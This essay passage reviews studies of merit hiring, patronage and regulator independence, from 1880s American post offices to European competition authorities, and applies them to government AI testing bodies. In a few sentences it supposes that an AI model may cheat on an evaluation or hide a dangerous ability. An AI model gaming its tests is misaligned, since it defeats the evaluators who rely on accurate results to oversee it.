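In the second version, most of the association comes through routes that Kolvani and Nistotskaya did not identify, and the competence route is no longer significant. They attribute this to the small number of observations (163, compared with 1,463 in the main analysis), and they may be right. Even in the main analysis, the difference between the impartiality and competence routes could be due to chance, so the results don't establish that impartiality matters more than competence.

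The measure of competence is also a poor match for the concept. Kolvani and Nistotskaya used the number of procedures, the time and the cost involved in registering a company. They acknowledge that this doesn't capture every dimension of competence, but they chose it because it fits the outcome closely and doesn't rely on officials' opinions of their own skill. Cheap and quick registration leads to more registrations however competent the officials are, and a parliament can order it. The measure also has very little in common with the ability to tell whether an AI model has cheated on a test. The impartiality route may look too strong for another reason. The same body of experts scored both merit and impartiality in each version, so an expert with a generally good opinion of a country would raise both scores.

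### Do experts rate the hiring or the country?

Most of this research relies on experts whose knowledge of a country's economic success can bias their ratings of its bureaucracy. Evans and Rauch raised this problem with the commercial risk ratings that economists had used earlier. The raters knew which economies were doing well and probably gave those countries good marks for everything. Evans and Rauch therefore asked experts for descriptions, such as the share of officials who had passed an examination, rather than judgments of quality. This helps, but the experts still answered after the growth had happened, when East Asia's economic success was well known.

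The Gothenburg survey is more exposed to bias because respondents can easily tell that "almost always" is the flattering answer to a statement about merit. The Regulatory Quality index is also based on perceptions. If people around the world think well of Denmark, it will score high on both merit and regulation, and the two scores will correlate even if hiring has no effect on regulation.

Nistotskaya and Cingolani reply that their question is about how governments hire, not how well they perform, which separates it from the outcome better than most indicators do. They also report that their scores have a correlation of 0.68 with those from Evans and Rauch's project across 26 countries (1 would be perfect agreement), but only 0.31 with another organisation's measure of civil service institutions across 91 countries. They prefer ratings of actual practice because civil service laws often change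 nothing. This gap between law and practice could explain the weak correlation, but so could inaccurate ratings.

Two other facts are stronger evidence against the idea that the experts were only grading countries on their general reputation for clean government. The result on new companies rests on government registrations, which don't depend on anyone's judgment. India also ranked ninth of 52, just ahead of the Netherlands and Canada, on the index of bureaucratic professionalism that Dahlström and colleagues built from merit recruitment and related features. Experts who were grading general reputation would hardly have put India that high.

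The ratings are also noisy. The Gothenburg survey averaged 7.8 experts per country, and only 30–39% of the people invited took part. Random errors of this kind usually make a link look weaker than it is, as Dahlström and colleagues note of their own results. A shared good opinion of a country, however, makes the link look stronger.

### Wealth, history and reverse causation

Rich, stable countries can afford good civil services, and good regulation may help make countries rich. Either could produce a correlation between merit hiring and good regulation even if hiring had no effect. Evans and Rauch report that developing countries with higher initial incomes were scarcely more Weberian on their scale (the correlation was 0.05). They also argue that bureaucracies change slowly, so the structures their experts described were already in place before 1970. Nistotskaya and Cingolani control for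 income in 1970 to address the same problem. These checks don't rule out unmeasured causes, such as trust between citizens or a long history of stable government. Nistotskaya and Cingolani list both reverse causation and omitted variables among the limits of their work.

Dahlström and colleagues went further and tried to account for reverse causation. They first controlled for corruption in 1996 and found that merit hiring went with a decline in corruption by 2008. However, the estimate for merit recruitment shrank to about a fifth of a standard deviation per point, and their broader index of professionalism was no longer statistically significant. They then used an instrumental variable, something that affects the supposed cause but should affect the outcome only through it. Their instrument was whether a country's administration was already bureaucratic in the eighteenth century or still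 treated offices as private property. The estimated effect of merit recruitment roughly doubled, to half a standard deviation per point, but this test covered only 28 countries. It also assumes that eighteenth-century administration affects corruption today only through hiring. That is hard to believe, because countries that built professional administrations early probably built courts, tax systems and parliaments differently too.

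The most serious challenge comes from *Bureaucracy and Growth* (2020) by Cornell, Knutsen and Teorell, who also co-wrote the corruption study. They used data on bureaucracies around the world, some of it going back to 1789, to compare each country with itself at different times. This controls for anything about a country that stays the same, such as its geography or colonial past. The effect of Weberian bureaucracy on growth was usually still positive, but modest and mostly not statistically significant. They concluded that earlier comparisons between countries had "vastly overstated" the relationship.

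This finding undermines the method used to link merit hiring to regulatory quality, but it doesn't refute the link itself, because the outcome studied was growth. Nistotskaya and Cingolani's estimates for merit hiring, including the 0.23 in the worked example, all come from comparing different countries at about the same time, because they had no historical data on merit recruitment. The part of their study that followed countries over time tested only the tenure of central bankers.

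Some evidence points the other way. Kolvani and Nistotskaya also compared each country with itself over time, and report results largely consistent with their main findings on new companies. Cornell and colleagues found that if an effect on growth exists, it is stronger in recent decades, possibly because production has become more complex or because early bureaucracies are hard to measure. The two studies could therefore both be right. Still, a true effect smaller than 0.23 seems more likely than a larger one, because the growth estimates shrank so much under the stricter comparison. Studies of single reforms provide stronger causal evidence, since they can compare the same offices before and after a change in hiring.

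### From national averages to one agency

Even a perfectly measured national effect would be weak evidence about an agency the size of AISI. The merit score covers the whole public sector, from ministries to local government, which Nistotskaya and Cingolani regard as the key problem with the measure. Britain could fill every post at AISI through patronage without visibly changing its national score. Fukuyama's warning about differences between agencies within one state applies here.

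Evans and Rauch come closest to studying individual agencies, because their experts described a few powerful economic bodies. They suggest that a state may need Weberian structures only in its strategic core. If so, a government could oversee AI well with one excellent agency and an ordinary civil service around it. But they measured national economic growth, not the agencies' performance, so they did not test this inference.

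The three AI bodies are also all at the low-patronage end of the range, whereas much of the variation in these studies is between countries where patronage is rare and countries where it is normal. In the ranking by Dahlström and colleagues, Britain came eighth of 52 and the United States twentieth, though the data are well over a decade old. The difference between an open competition and a direct offer to a well-known researcher, or between a two-year contract and a permanent post, is far smaller than the difference between Denmark and a patronage state. The national data don't show whether such small differences matter.

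These measures of good regulation also fit AI oversight poorly. The World Bank's index gives higher scores to rules that promote the private sector, and the Doing Business ranking gives higher scores to rules that are light for local firms. An AI regulator that delayed a profitable model after discovering it had a dangerous ability would be doing its job, but business people might well mark the country down for it. A country could score high on either measure and still oversee a powerful industry weakly.

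The reasons merit hiring helps apply to a single agency better than the effect sizes estimated across countries do. Officials whose jobs are controlled by a minister have the same incentive to please that minister whatever the national average for merit hiring, and a public notice, fixed criteria and a panel can improve one appointment as well as many. On this reasoning, CAISI's fast-track hiring would be more reliable if a panel made the final choice.

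## Does merit hiring itself cause the better results?

The effect of merit hiring is easier to isolate when one government changes its hiring rules in some offices years before others. The offices share the same laws and national politics, so the late ones show roughly what would have happened to the early ones without the reform.

Economists call the usual calculation "difference-in-differences". Suppose misdirected letters fall by 30% in post offices that adopt entrance exams, and by 12% over the same years in offices that don't (the figures are invented). Something that affected both groups, such as better railways, might explain the shared 12% fall, so the calculation attributes only the other 18 percentage points to the reform. Permanent differences between offices don't affect the result, as in the studies that followed countries over time. The method fails if the two groups already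 had different trends, so researchers check whether the trends matched before the reform.

### Post offices and customs houses after 1883

Under the 19th-century American "spoils system", the winning party gave government jobs to its supporters and often took part of their salaries in return. The Pendleton Act of 1883 required open, competitive exams for some of these jobs. Outside Washington, it first applied only to post offices and customs districts with at least 50 employees.

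*Strengthening State Capacity* (Aneja and Xu, 2023) studied post offices in 2,319 cities between 1879 and 1901. The merit-hiring reform reached 23 large cities in 1883 and, by presidential order, another 556 in 1893. The study's main measure was the number of errors each office made in routing mail to other cities. Agents from a separate branch of the postal service recorded these errors, so an office couldn't underreport its own.

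Errors fell by about 20% in reformed cities compared with unreformed ones, or by about 15% once Aneja and Xu controlled for office size. The two groups had followed similar trends before the reform. The results were also similar for the 1883 and 1893 reforms, which makes it unlikely that another event in the 1880s caused them. In a smaller set of cities with home delivery, each carrier handled 8–10% more mail after the reform, and the cost per item fell by 10–12%.

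Moreira and Pérez (2021), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, applied the same method to the customs service, which collected more than half of federal revenue. They compared the 11 districts that had to use exams with smaller districts that had at least ten employees. Recruits to posts with exams became 9 percentage points more likely to have worked in a profession such as law or accounting, a large rise given that fewer than 10% had such a background before. Yet the reformed districts did not clearly collect more money, spend less or collect more per dollar spent.

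| | Post offices (Aneja and Xu) | Customs houses (Moreira and Pérez) |
|---|---|---|
| Offices reformed | 23 in 1883, 556 in 1893 | 11 in 1883 |
| Background of recruits | No clear change | Better in posts with exams |
| Staff departures | 25–28% lower per year | 27% lower over two years |
| Main outcome | 15–20% fewer delivery errors | No clear change in revenue per dollar spent |
| Posts without exams | None among clerks and carriers | Those paying under $900 a year, plus political heads and their assistants |

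### Why the two results differ

Chance may explain part of the difference. With only 11 reformed districts, Moreira and Pérez could rule out a revenue increase above 21%, but not one of 10%. Aneja and Xu note that their own estimate lies within the margin of error of the customs result, so the two findings are compatible.

The outcomes also differ in how closely they reflect the staff's work. A clerk who learns the routes will misdirect fewer letters. Customs revenue depends heavily on how much the country imports, and it doesn't measure how quickly officials cleared goods or how accurately they applied the tariff.

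Politicians also found a way around the customs exams. Posts that paid less than $900 a year were exempt, and managers could take a post out of the exam system by lowering its salary or changing its title. In the reformed districts, the share of staff in exempt posts rose by 18 percentage points, from less than 15% before the Act. The number of exempt employees grew by 62%, while the number in posts with exams fell by about 20% (not quite statistically significant). In Burlington, Vermont, the number of posts with exams fell from 21 to three under one head of the customs house. People in the low-paid posts tended to have weaker professional backgrounds, so the growth in exempt posts probably offset some of the benefit of better recruits elsewhere. The post offices had no such loophole, because the rules covered every clerk and carrier.

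Moreira and Pérez offer a second explanation, that the "collectors" who ran the customs districts remained political appointees. To test whether collectors mattered, they looked at 33 who died in office, since a death changes the leader at a time nobody chose. The variance of district spending was 76% higher around these deaths than normal, though the evidence for an effect on revenue was weaker. In the published version, Moreira and Pérez (2024) call the reform's incomplete reach "key" to its partial success. Postmasters in large cities also remained political appointees, so the exempt posts explain the contrast with the post offices better than the collectors do.

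### Better recruits or fewer dismissals?

The post offices improved without any clear improvement in the people they hired. Only new recruits had to take the exam, and five years after the reform, patronage appointees still made up half the staff of the average reformed office. Aneja and Xu found little change in recruits' age, literacy or origins, although these are crude measures of ability.

About 18% of postal workers left in an average year, and the reform cut this by 4.5–5 percentage points. The drop came in presidential election years, when politicians had previously dismissed staff in large numbers, and errors also fell most in those years. Workers hired through patronage stayed longer, as did those hired by exam. Xu concluded in the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024) that lower turnover seemed to be the main reason for the gains.

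This sounds like an argument for tenure protection instead of merit recruitment, but it is unclear how much tenure protection the Act gave. Aneja and Xu say it protected staff from arbitrary dismissal. Moreira and Pérez say it gave no tenure, and quote the Civil Service Commission, which wrote in 1883 that politicians could still remove people "for even the most partisan and selfish reasons". Staff could not be fired for refusing to pay or work for a party, but there was no general rule requiring just cause for dismissal until 1912.

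Turnover fell anyway, probably because a politician who dismissed a clerk could no longer give the job to a friend. The replacement had to come from the top four scorers in the exam. The Commission predicted that this would remove most of the temptation to dismiss people unfairly. If this explanation is right, merit hiring did cause the better postal service, mainly by removing the reason to fire people who had learned the job.

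In other work, exams do seem to have selected better people. Moreira and Pérez cite Estrada's study of Mexican teachers, in which pupils scored higher on tests when schools recruited teachers by competitive exam instead of letting the teachers' union choose. They also discuss Ornaghi's research on American police departments. Crime was lower in cities whose police had a merit system, but Ornaghi found no change in officers' qualifications or turnover. That could mean merit systems work partly through incentives, or that the census data were too coarse to show a change in staff.

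### What happens when politicians choose

Studies of patronage address the question by examining hiring based on political ties rather than merit. Several of them compare towns where a party won by a few votes with towns where it lost by a few, because these towns are very similar and the result is almost random.

*Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) used close mayoral elections in Brazil to compare the careers of people who had backed the winning and losing parties, as council candidates or donors. Backing the winner raised the chance of having a public job from 22.5% to 33%. Most of the gain was in posts that didn't require a competitive exam. Supporters tended to lose these jobs when their party next lost power. They also had no advantage in neighbouring towns that their party ran, which makes shared ideology an unlikely explanation.

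Less qualified supporters benefited more. For jobs that required a university degree, backing the winner raised a council candidate's chances of being hired by 6.9 percentage points if the candidate lacked the degree and by 5.4 points if the candidate had it. The increase was also 38% smaller for candidates in the top third of previous private-sector earnings than for those in the bottom third. However, Colonnelli and colleagues did not measure how well anyone did the job. They also mention an earlier study that found no significant evidence of this pattern among ordinary party members, who had probably done less to earn a reward.

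Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared school test scores in Brazilian towns where the governing party narrowly lost with scores in towns where it narrowly held on. Scores were 0.05–0.08 standard deviations lower after a change of party, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 47th or 48th. In a 2018 draft, Akhtari and colleagues reported that the replacement rate rose by 28 percentage points for head teachers and 11 points for teachers. Local schools that the mayor did not control had neither lower scores nor more staff replacements, which rules out causes that would affect a whole town, such as a recession. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with minor computational differences.

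The new heads had less experience and the new teachers less education, but this explains only part of the fall in scores. Staff in the affected schools also reported less training and less collaboration, so the disruption itself probably did harm, which fits the evidence from the American post offices. Formal job security did not keep a school's staff together. About two-thirds of teachers in these municipal schools had passed an exam and had job security, but the town could still transfer them to another school, and it could appoint most heads as it liked.

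*The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2018) can separate effort from ability because it compares the same British colonial governors under different superiors. Until 1930, the Secretary of State for the Colonies appointed governors at will. Governors served for six years, but the Secretary of State changed about every three. A governor could therefore gain a superior who was a relative, a fellow aristocrat or a former pupil of the same elite school, without having moved or done anything himself. The sample in Xu's 2017 draft covered all 456 governors of 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966.

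A governor raised about 4% less revenue a year when he had such a connection than when he governed the same colony without one. Xu explained in Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage* that this was mainly because connected governors gave the settler elite more tax exemptions. Connected governors also got posts with salaries about 10% higher. A governor's ability doesn't change when his cousin becomes a minister, so the loss of revenue almost certainly came from weaker incentives.

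Both gaps disappeared after 1930, when an independent board began to oversee appointments. This is weaker evidence for the reform than the postal study, because the board covered every colony at once and left no unreformed group for comparison. The depression and the end of the empire also changed colonial government after 1930. The board did not use competitive exams. If it caused the improvement, independent checks on discretionary appointments can provide some of the benefits of an exam, which would be useful for posts where nobody can write a good exam.

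### Political appointees and career managers

In *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, Lewis (2007) found that federal programmes whose bureau chiefs were political appointees scored systematically lower than those whose chiefs came from the civil service. The scores came from the Bush administration's budget office, which graded programmes from 0 to 100, with half the marks for results and the rest for purpose, planning and management.

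The appointees were better educated, and more of them had managed companies or non-profits, but neither advantage was associated with better scores. Better scores were associated with experience in the same bureau and longer time in the job. Hiring a highly qualified outsider may therefore help less than governments expect if that person leaves quickly.

Lewis's comparison does not come from a natural experiment. Presidents may send appointees to programmes that are already in trouble, and some kinds of programme are harder to run well. Agencies and budget examiners also filled in the grading questionnaire together, so experienced civil servants might get higher grades because they are better at the paperwork. Lewis argues that random grading errors would hide a real difference rather than create a false one, and that statistical controls can account for known biases. This defence is reasonable,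 but it doesn't cover unidentified biases.

Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, examined 1,016 programmes and found that those run by appointees from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or career professionals. An AI testing body whose director comes from a university or company is therefore in a different position from one run by a campaign worker, even if a politician appoints both directors.

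### The case against merit systems

An exam can test the wrong skills, but the customs exams suited the work. They covered spelling, handwriting and arithmetic, with bookkeeping for clerks and a practical measuring task for "gaugers". Moreira and Pérez contrast them with the British civil service exams, which, according to the political scientist Merilee Grindle, only people with an elite education could be expected to pass. A standard exam for AI evaluators might be fair to everyone and still be out of date within a year. Work samples and research interviews are easier to update, but they depend more on the assessors' judgement.

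Strong job protection may also keep people who do little work in their posts. Moreira and Pérez looked for signs of reduced effort in customs revenue from fines and storage fees. Officers had a lot of discretion over fines, and districts could keep this money for their own running costs, so staff who cared less about their superiors' goals would probably have collected less. The estimates were negative but not statistically significant. This is a weak test of whether strong protection reduces effort, because managers could still dismiss these officers. Brazil gives its exam recruits much stronger protection. After three years, they can lose their jobs only for misconduct and after a court ruling. None of these studies measures how much poor performance results from such a rule.

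The reform kept many patronage appointees in their post office jobs, presumably including some of the incompetent and drunken staff contemporaries complained about, but service still improved. The benefit of keeping experienced clerks and carriers therefore seems to have outweighed the harm of keeping bad ones.

A third objection is that slow, rigid hiring loses good candidates. Lewis summarises a long-standing argument that low public pay and civil service rules push the most talented people into private companies, and that political appointments can bring some of them back. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Moreira and Pérez note that some developed countries have recently made it easier to hire and dismiss public employees. They also call the direct evidence on whether less political control helps governments hire and keep better people "remarkably limited".

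The 19th-century studies are not evidence against this objection, because the government then had plenty of applicants. Between 1883 and 1893, nearly 22,000 people took the customs exams and about 2,800 got jobs, roughly eight candidates for each appointment. A delay of several months does little damage with that many applicants, but it could be ruinous when only a few dozen people can do the work and most of them have offers from AI companies. This is the strongest argument against copying a traditional merit system, but it concerns the speed and form of the process, and a panel can compare three candidates against published criteria in a week.

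### From mail clerks to model testers

The finding about turnover is probably the one that applies best to a small research team. Evaluators learn how their test software fails, what to ask each company for and which results to distrust. Much of this knowledge isn't written down, and few people on a team of 30 share it. If a new government replaced ten of them at once, the damage could well be greater than in a post office, where the remaining staff could cover the same routes. But merit rules prevent only the departures that politicians cause, not those of evaluators who leave for better-paid jobs.

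Neither the gains in the post offices nor low corruption in the country comparisons depended on lifetime careers. The average postal worker in Aneja and Xu's data had served only 1.4 years, and the reform added about 0.6–0.7 years. Contracts of two or three years could plausibly give an AI testing body most of the same benefit, as long as they don't all end when the government changes.

Selection seemed to matter little in the post offices, but that finding is a much poorer guide to AI oversight. Most literate adults could learn to sort mail, so it made little difference which of them got the job. AI evaluators probably differ far more in ability, since one may notice that a model has cheated on a test when another would accept the score. Teaching, the subject of the Mexican result, is closer to AI testing, although it is a more settled profession. The postal gain of 15–20% is also a poor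 basis for predicting the size of any gain in AI oversight, because the task, labour market and measure of error are different.

The customs houses offer a useful lesson about loopholes in merit rules. A minister who can't choose the testers may still be able to choose their director, hire outside contractors or hand the final report to another office. Merit rules that cover only the testers would leave all three options open. The director's post deserves particular attention because a small team has few layers of management between its head and its findings.

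The closest parallel to AI testing may be economic forecasting, where government experts also produce technical findings that can embarrass politicians. Lewis reviews research on American state governments in which the most accurate forecasts came from agencies that had either a politically appointed director with career staff or a career director with staff who could be dismissed at will. Among federal agencies, agency design made no difference to the accuracy of current-year forecasts. This counts against the idea that more protection at every level always produces better analysis, and it suggests that merit-hired testers could do good work under a political head. But errors in a revenue forecast become clear within a year or two, whereas a dangerous ability that testers missed, or that their director played down, could stay hidden until someone used it.

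## Does independence from politicians improve a regulator's work?

Merit rules protect individual officials. A government can also protect a whole agency, for example by giving its head a fixed term or by barring ministers from overturning its decisions. Political scientists have studied these protections mainly in central banks and economic regulators, and disagree about how much the protections achieve.

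### Why politicians give up control

One argument for independence is credible commitment, which means making a promise believable by giving up the power to break it. In the standard example, a government promises stable prices but may later want to boost employment before an election, even if that causes inflation. Employers and unions expect this and raise prices and wages early, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. People are more likely to believe the promise if it comes from a central bank whose governors don't face re-election. Similarly, investors may avoid a regulated industry if a minister can cut its prices to win votes. An AI testing body could face the same problem if a domestic company's model failed a test shortly before an election.

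The other argument is that independence protects technical judgement. Koop and Hanretty's *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* explains why an official in an agency might use expertise better than an equally able official in a ministry. Ministry staff may have to consult generalist superiors and political leaders, and rules may restrict their use of consultants and short-term experts. Some theorists reply that only "zealots" who care deeply about policy will bother to become experts, while protected "slackers" will not. Koop and Hanretty expect this to matter less among regulators, because industry also values their expertise. This is certainly true of people who can test AI models, but industry's demand for them also makes them more likely to leave.

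These arguments don't explain why politicians in power would give up influence. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, offers two motives: they need credibility, and they fear that opponents will win office and reverse existing policies. Guidi (2015), in *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, mentions a third, that an independent agency takes the blame for unpopular decisions.

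Mueller (2015), in *Insulation or Patronage*, models the fear of losing office mathematically. Two groups compete for power, and each has its own politician and its own official. An official can specialise in providing a public good worth 1 to everybody, or in extracting a benefit worth τ for one group at the other's expense. Specialists succeed at their own task with probability *h* and at the other task with probability 1 − *h*. A politician who can choose freely will prefer an incompetent ally to a competent opponent whenever τ is at least 2*h* − 1. If τ is 1 or more, officials have no incentive to become competent, and both specialise in extraction.

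The table uses invented values, *h* = 0.8 and τ = 1.5, to show what the current leader's group can expect after the next election.

| Who chooses the official | Leader's side wins | Other side wins |
|---|---|---|
| The politician in power | 0.2 + (0.8 × 1.5) = 1.4 | 0.2 − (0.8 × 1.5) = −1.0 |
| A neutral commission | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The commission is equally likely to pick a competent official from either group, so the extracted benefits cancel out on average and its figure is the same in both columns. A leader with probability *p* of staying in power expects 1.4*p* − 1.0(1 − *p*) from patronage. This is more than 0.8 only if *p* is above 75%, so a less secure leader does better by giving up control.

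Mueller finds some support for this in central banks, whose independence seems to change after political competition does. He acknowledges that other models predict the opposite, since competition also gives politicians a reason to buy support with jobs. His result also requires that the next government can't quickly undo the reform. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) point out that if politicians can easily abolish an agency, the commitment problem has only been "relocated". Any institute that ministers set up without a statute has this weakness, because their successors can close it or change its job without asking parliament.

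### Competition authorities in 30 countries

Koop and Hanretty tested whether more independent agencies do better work. They studied competition authorities, which investigate cartels, mergers and abuses of market power, in 30 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Their data contain 315 annual observations from 2005 to 2014. They left out authorities inside ministries, which would have excluded both AISI and CAISI, so they compared more independent agencies only with less independent ones.

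The researchers measured quality using star ratings from *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication. It surveys people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists, and its staff adjust the results after conducting interviews and reviewing budgets, caseloads and staffing. Authorities receive one to five stars, with higher marks for pursuing politically sensitive cases, winning in court and using up-to-date economic methods, but not for how competitive the country's economy is. The ratings are a better model for judging AI testers than most measures of regulation because they reflect the quality of the work rather than its distant effects.

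Koop and Hanretty scored formal independence from 18 features of each authority's legal design, such as the length of the head's term and the rules for dismissal. They scored political accountability separately, from 11 duties to inform politicians, such as sending parliament an annual report. The two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.16). They then estimated how the chance of earning at least four stars changes when one characteristic of an otherwise average authority changes.

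| Change to an average authority | Chance of four stars or more |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Independence rises to the top fifth | Just over 40% |
| Legal powers rise to the top fifth | Similar to the effect of independence |
| The country joins the EU | Similar to the effect of independence |
| The authority gains 100 staff | Higher than 20%, but a smaller rise than for independence |
| Accountability rises to the top fifth | 11.6% |

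The effect of independence was statistically significant in all six versions of the analysis. More accountability was associated with lower ratings, though not significantly in every version, and there was no good evidence that it made independence more effective. Koop and Hanretty suggest that routine plans and budgets may create paperwork, or that agencies may anticipate what politicians want to read. They still favour accountability for democratic reasons, even if it has drawbacks. Their result is a reason to doubt the value of standard annual reports, but we can't infer from it what happens when testers have to explain a particular finding to a parliamentary committee.

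Staffing, legal powers and the general effectiveness of a country's government each had a separate positive effect. The modest gain from 100 extra staff could mislead, because the model assumes each extra person matters less in a large authority. Its coefficients imply that doubling the staff of an average authority would raise the chance of four stars from 20% to about 40%, roughly the same gain as from independence. Half the observations were of authorities with fewer than 100 competition staff, closer to the size of an AI testing body. However, staff numbers no longer had a significant effect when Koop and Hanretty measured them relative to the size of the economy. Neither an authority's age nor its specialisation made a clear difference.

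Independence was substantially associated with quality, but it was one of several factors. Germany's Federal Cartel Office rose from four stars to five even though its independence score was well below average. Mexico's authority had the highest independence score of all after a 2013 reform but got three stars.

The study may also overstate the effect. The publication's ratings are higher for authorities that take on former state-owned companies and anticompetitive government schemes, which comes close to rating them for acting independently. Lawyers who believe in independent agencies might also rate them generously. And governments that grant independence may already care more about competition policy, in ways the study's controls don't account for.

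Guidi scored the independence of competition authorities in 27 EU countries from 1993 to 2009 and found no significant link with foreign investment or consumer prices. This is a weak test, since competition cases affect only a small part of what drives prices, as Guidi notes. His earlier working paper, *Does Independence Affect Regulatory Performance?* (2011), found that more independent authorities investigated more cases and issued more decisions. Together, the studies suggest that independence probably helps agencies do more and better work, but nobody has shown that this noticeably benefits the public.

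### How far a statute predicts behaviour

Koop and Hanretty measured what the law says. In an earlier study, the same two researchers asked whether politicians respect it. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, collected the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulatory agencies in 17 Western European countries. Since nobody can observe political pressure directly, they relied on two signs of it:

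- **Vulnerability** is the share of changes of government that a change of chief executive follows within six months. The Greek financial markets regulator lost its chief after one of five changes of government, which gives 0.2.
- **Turnover** is 1 divided by the average number of years that chief executives serve. An average of four years gives 0.25.

They combined the two into a score for actual independence. Low turnover could also mean that a chief executive always obeys, but the few who had served for 12 years or more did not seem obedient. One Swedish environmental regulator successfully opposed his government's plan to dam a river.

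Agencies with stronger legal protection had more actual independence, but Hanretty and Koop call the effect "only modest". An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised the score for actual independence by around 0.2, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. A similar increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had by far the largest effect. Greece would have needed both Norway's respect for law and one of the strongest statutes in the sample to make its regulator as independent as Germany's.

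Even this modest effect depends somewhat on the method of analysis. The simple correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03, so the link appears only after adjusting for differences between countries. It was also not statistically significant when Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or 12 months of a change of government instead of six. Maggetti (2007) used a different method to compare 16 Western European regulators and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

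Politicians can respond to an agency's legal independence by appointing people with ties to governing parties to lead it. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, examined about 700 senior appointments in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. The share of appointees with ties to a governing party was 14% in the fifth of cases with the least legal independence and 35% in the fifth with the most. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of such an appointment rose from 3% at the lowest level of independence to 26% at the highest. The odds were almost three times higher for chief executives than for other senior posts.

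Ennser-Jedenastik does not assume that people with party ties are incompetent. His earlier research found that strong legal protection helped chief executives with links to the opposition stay in office. But when the law makes an agency head harder to remove, politicians also have more reason to pick an ally at the start. An AI testing body with a protected director would therefore need a credible way to select that director, or the protection might preserve one government's choice.

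### Autonomy through reputation

Some agencies gain autonomy with little help from the law. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter (2001) examined why some US federal departments could shape national policy between 1862 and 1928. In 1905, Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Agriculture Department, wanted to take over the national forest reserves from the Interior Department. Joseph Cannon, the powerful Speaker of the House, opposed him, but Pinchot patiently persuaded Cannon's colleagues and won control of the reserves.

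Carpenter attributes this to the reputation for competence that such officials had built among many different groups. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012), a summary of his argument, credits mid-level bureau chiefs with innovations such as parcel post and the Food and Drug Act, often despite indifference or opposition in Congress. Their supporters included farmers, academics and businesses, so a politician who overruled them risked annoying all of these groups at once. The Post Office and the Agriculture Department gained this autonomy, while the Interior Department did not.

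Officials overcoming politicians is hard to tell apart from politicians quietly getting what they wanted. The political scientist Samuel Kernell argues that Congress used the Post Office to close small rural post offices while hiding its own support for the closures. adambrown.info's *State building through reputation building*, a set of notes on Carpenter's postal research, calls Kernell's evidence persuasive. If Kernell is right, the closures are a poor example of officials overcoming politicians.

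For a new institute without a statute, Carpenter's theory predicts that autonomy will come late and will depend on the staff. The institute would first have to produce findings that specialists respect, and then become useful to groups that don't all depend on the same minister, such as other governments, academics, security agencies and companies. This reverses the usual order, in which the law grants independence and competence follows. It also makes early hiring especially important, because a few poor evaluations could damage the institute's credibility before it has built a reputation.

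A good reputation does not reliably protect an agency, though. AISI was well regarded when it lost early access to new models in September 2026. An institute that depends on companies for access also has a reason to stay on good terms with them, which may make it reluctant to report bad results. Success stories such as Pinchot's show little about how many competent agencies politicians overruled anyway.

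### The case for political control

Guidi observes that independence from politics is above all independence from voters, so it is worth having only if it produces better policy. Some critics would reject it even then. In *The Separation of Powers*, the Pacific Legal Foundation, an American group that campaigns for limited government, calls the argument that experts should act when legislators can't agree "blatantly antidemocratic". On this view, gridlock protects people from bad laws, and officials who get around it are making a decision that belongs to elected representatives.

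An agency free from political supervision may also pursue its own aims or become careless. Koop and Hanretty list superficial investigations, skipped procedures and misuse of funds among the risks. Political review can sometimes improve technical work. AEI's *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies* contends that independent US agencies have often lagged in rigorous economic analysis, which the White House requires of ordinary executive agencies. But another article from the same think tank, *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, warns that White House review ties decisions more closely to changing political priorities and makes them harder to predict.

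Fukuyama argues that agencies perform worse with either too little or too much autonomy, a relationship he describes as an inverted U. Koop and Hanretty's finding doesn't rule this out, because their model assumes a straight-line relationship, which can't show a peak, and their sample includes no agencies entirely free of political control. Fukuyama's argument is plausible but largely untested for regulators, so the best level of autonomy for an AI body is unknown.

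The democratic objection applies much more strongly to a regulator than to a testing institute. A regulator that fines a company or delays a product is using public power, which voters have a good claim to influence. A testing institute reports results, such as how many intrusion tasks a model solved. Ministers can still decide which threats to study, how much risk to accept and how to respond to the results. Barring them from changing the reported number of solved tasks takes very little from voters and protects them from a considerable loss. This justifies giving the institute more independence over its methods and findings than over its priorities.

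Regulators can also be independent without being secretive. In *Assessing the Democratic Deficit of Regulatory Authorities*, Maman, Jordana and colleagues examined 49 regulatory bodies, mostly in Europe, and found that the more independent ones had slightly stronger formal duties of accountability. They found no clear relationship between independence and formal transparency.

### Which protections have evidence behind them?

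The studies test bundles of legal protections, so they can't show how much any single protection helps. Their scores give each protection a weight that reflects how sharply it separates more independent agencies from less independent ones. The table compares some of these weights.

| Protection | Hanretty and Koop's study of chief executives | Koop and Hanretty's study of competition authorities |
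|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the head | 1.16 | 1.1 |
| Limits on the reasons for dismissing the head | 0.58 | 0.9 |
| Any rules on dismissing the head | 0.16 | 225.5 |
| Control of the budget | 0.16 | 0.0 |
| Control of internal organisation | 0.48 | 0.0 |

A protection with a low weight may still be useful. Almost every competition authority controls its own budget, for example, so budget control can't explain why some do better than others. The very large difference in the weight for dismissal rules is a reason not to rely much on any one number.

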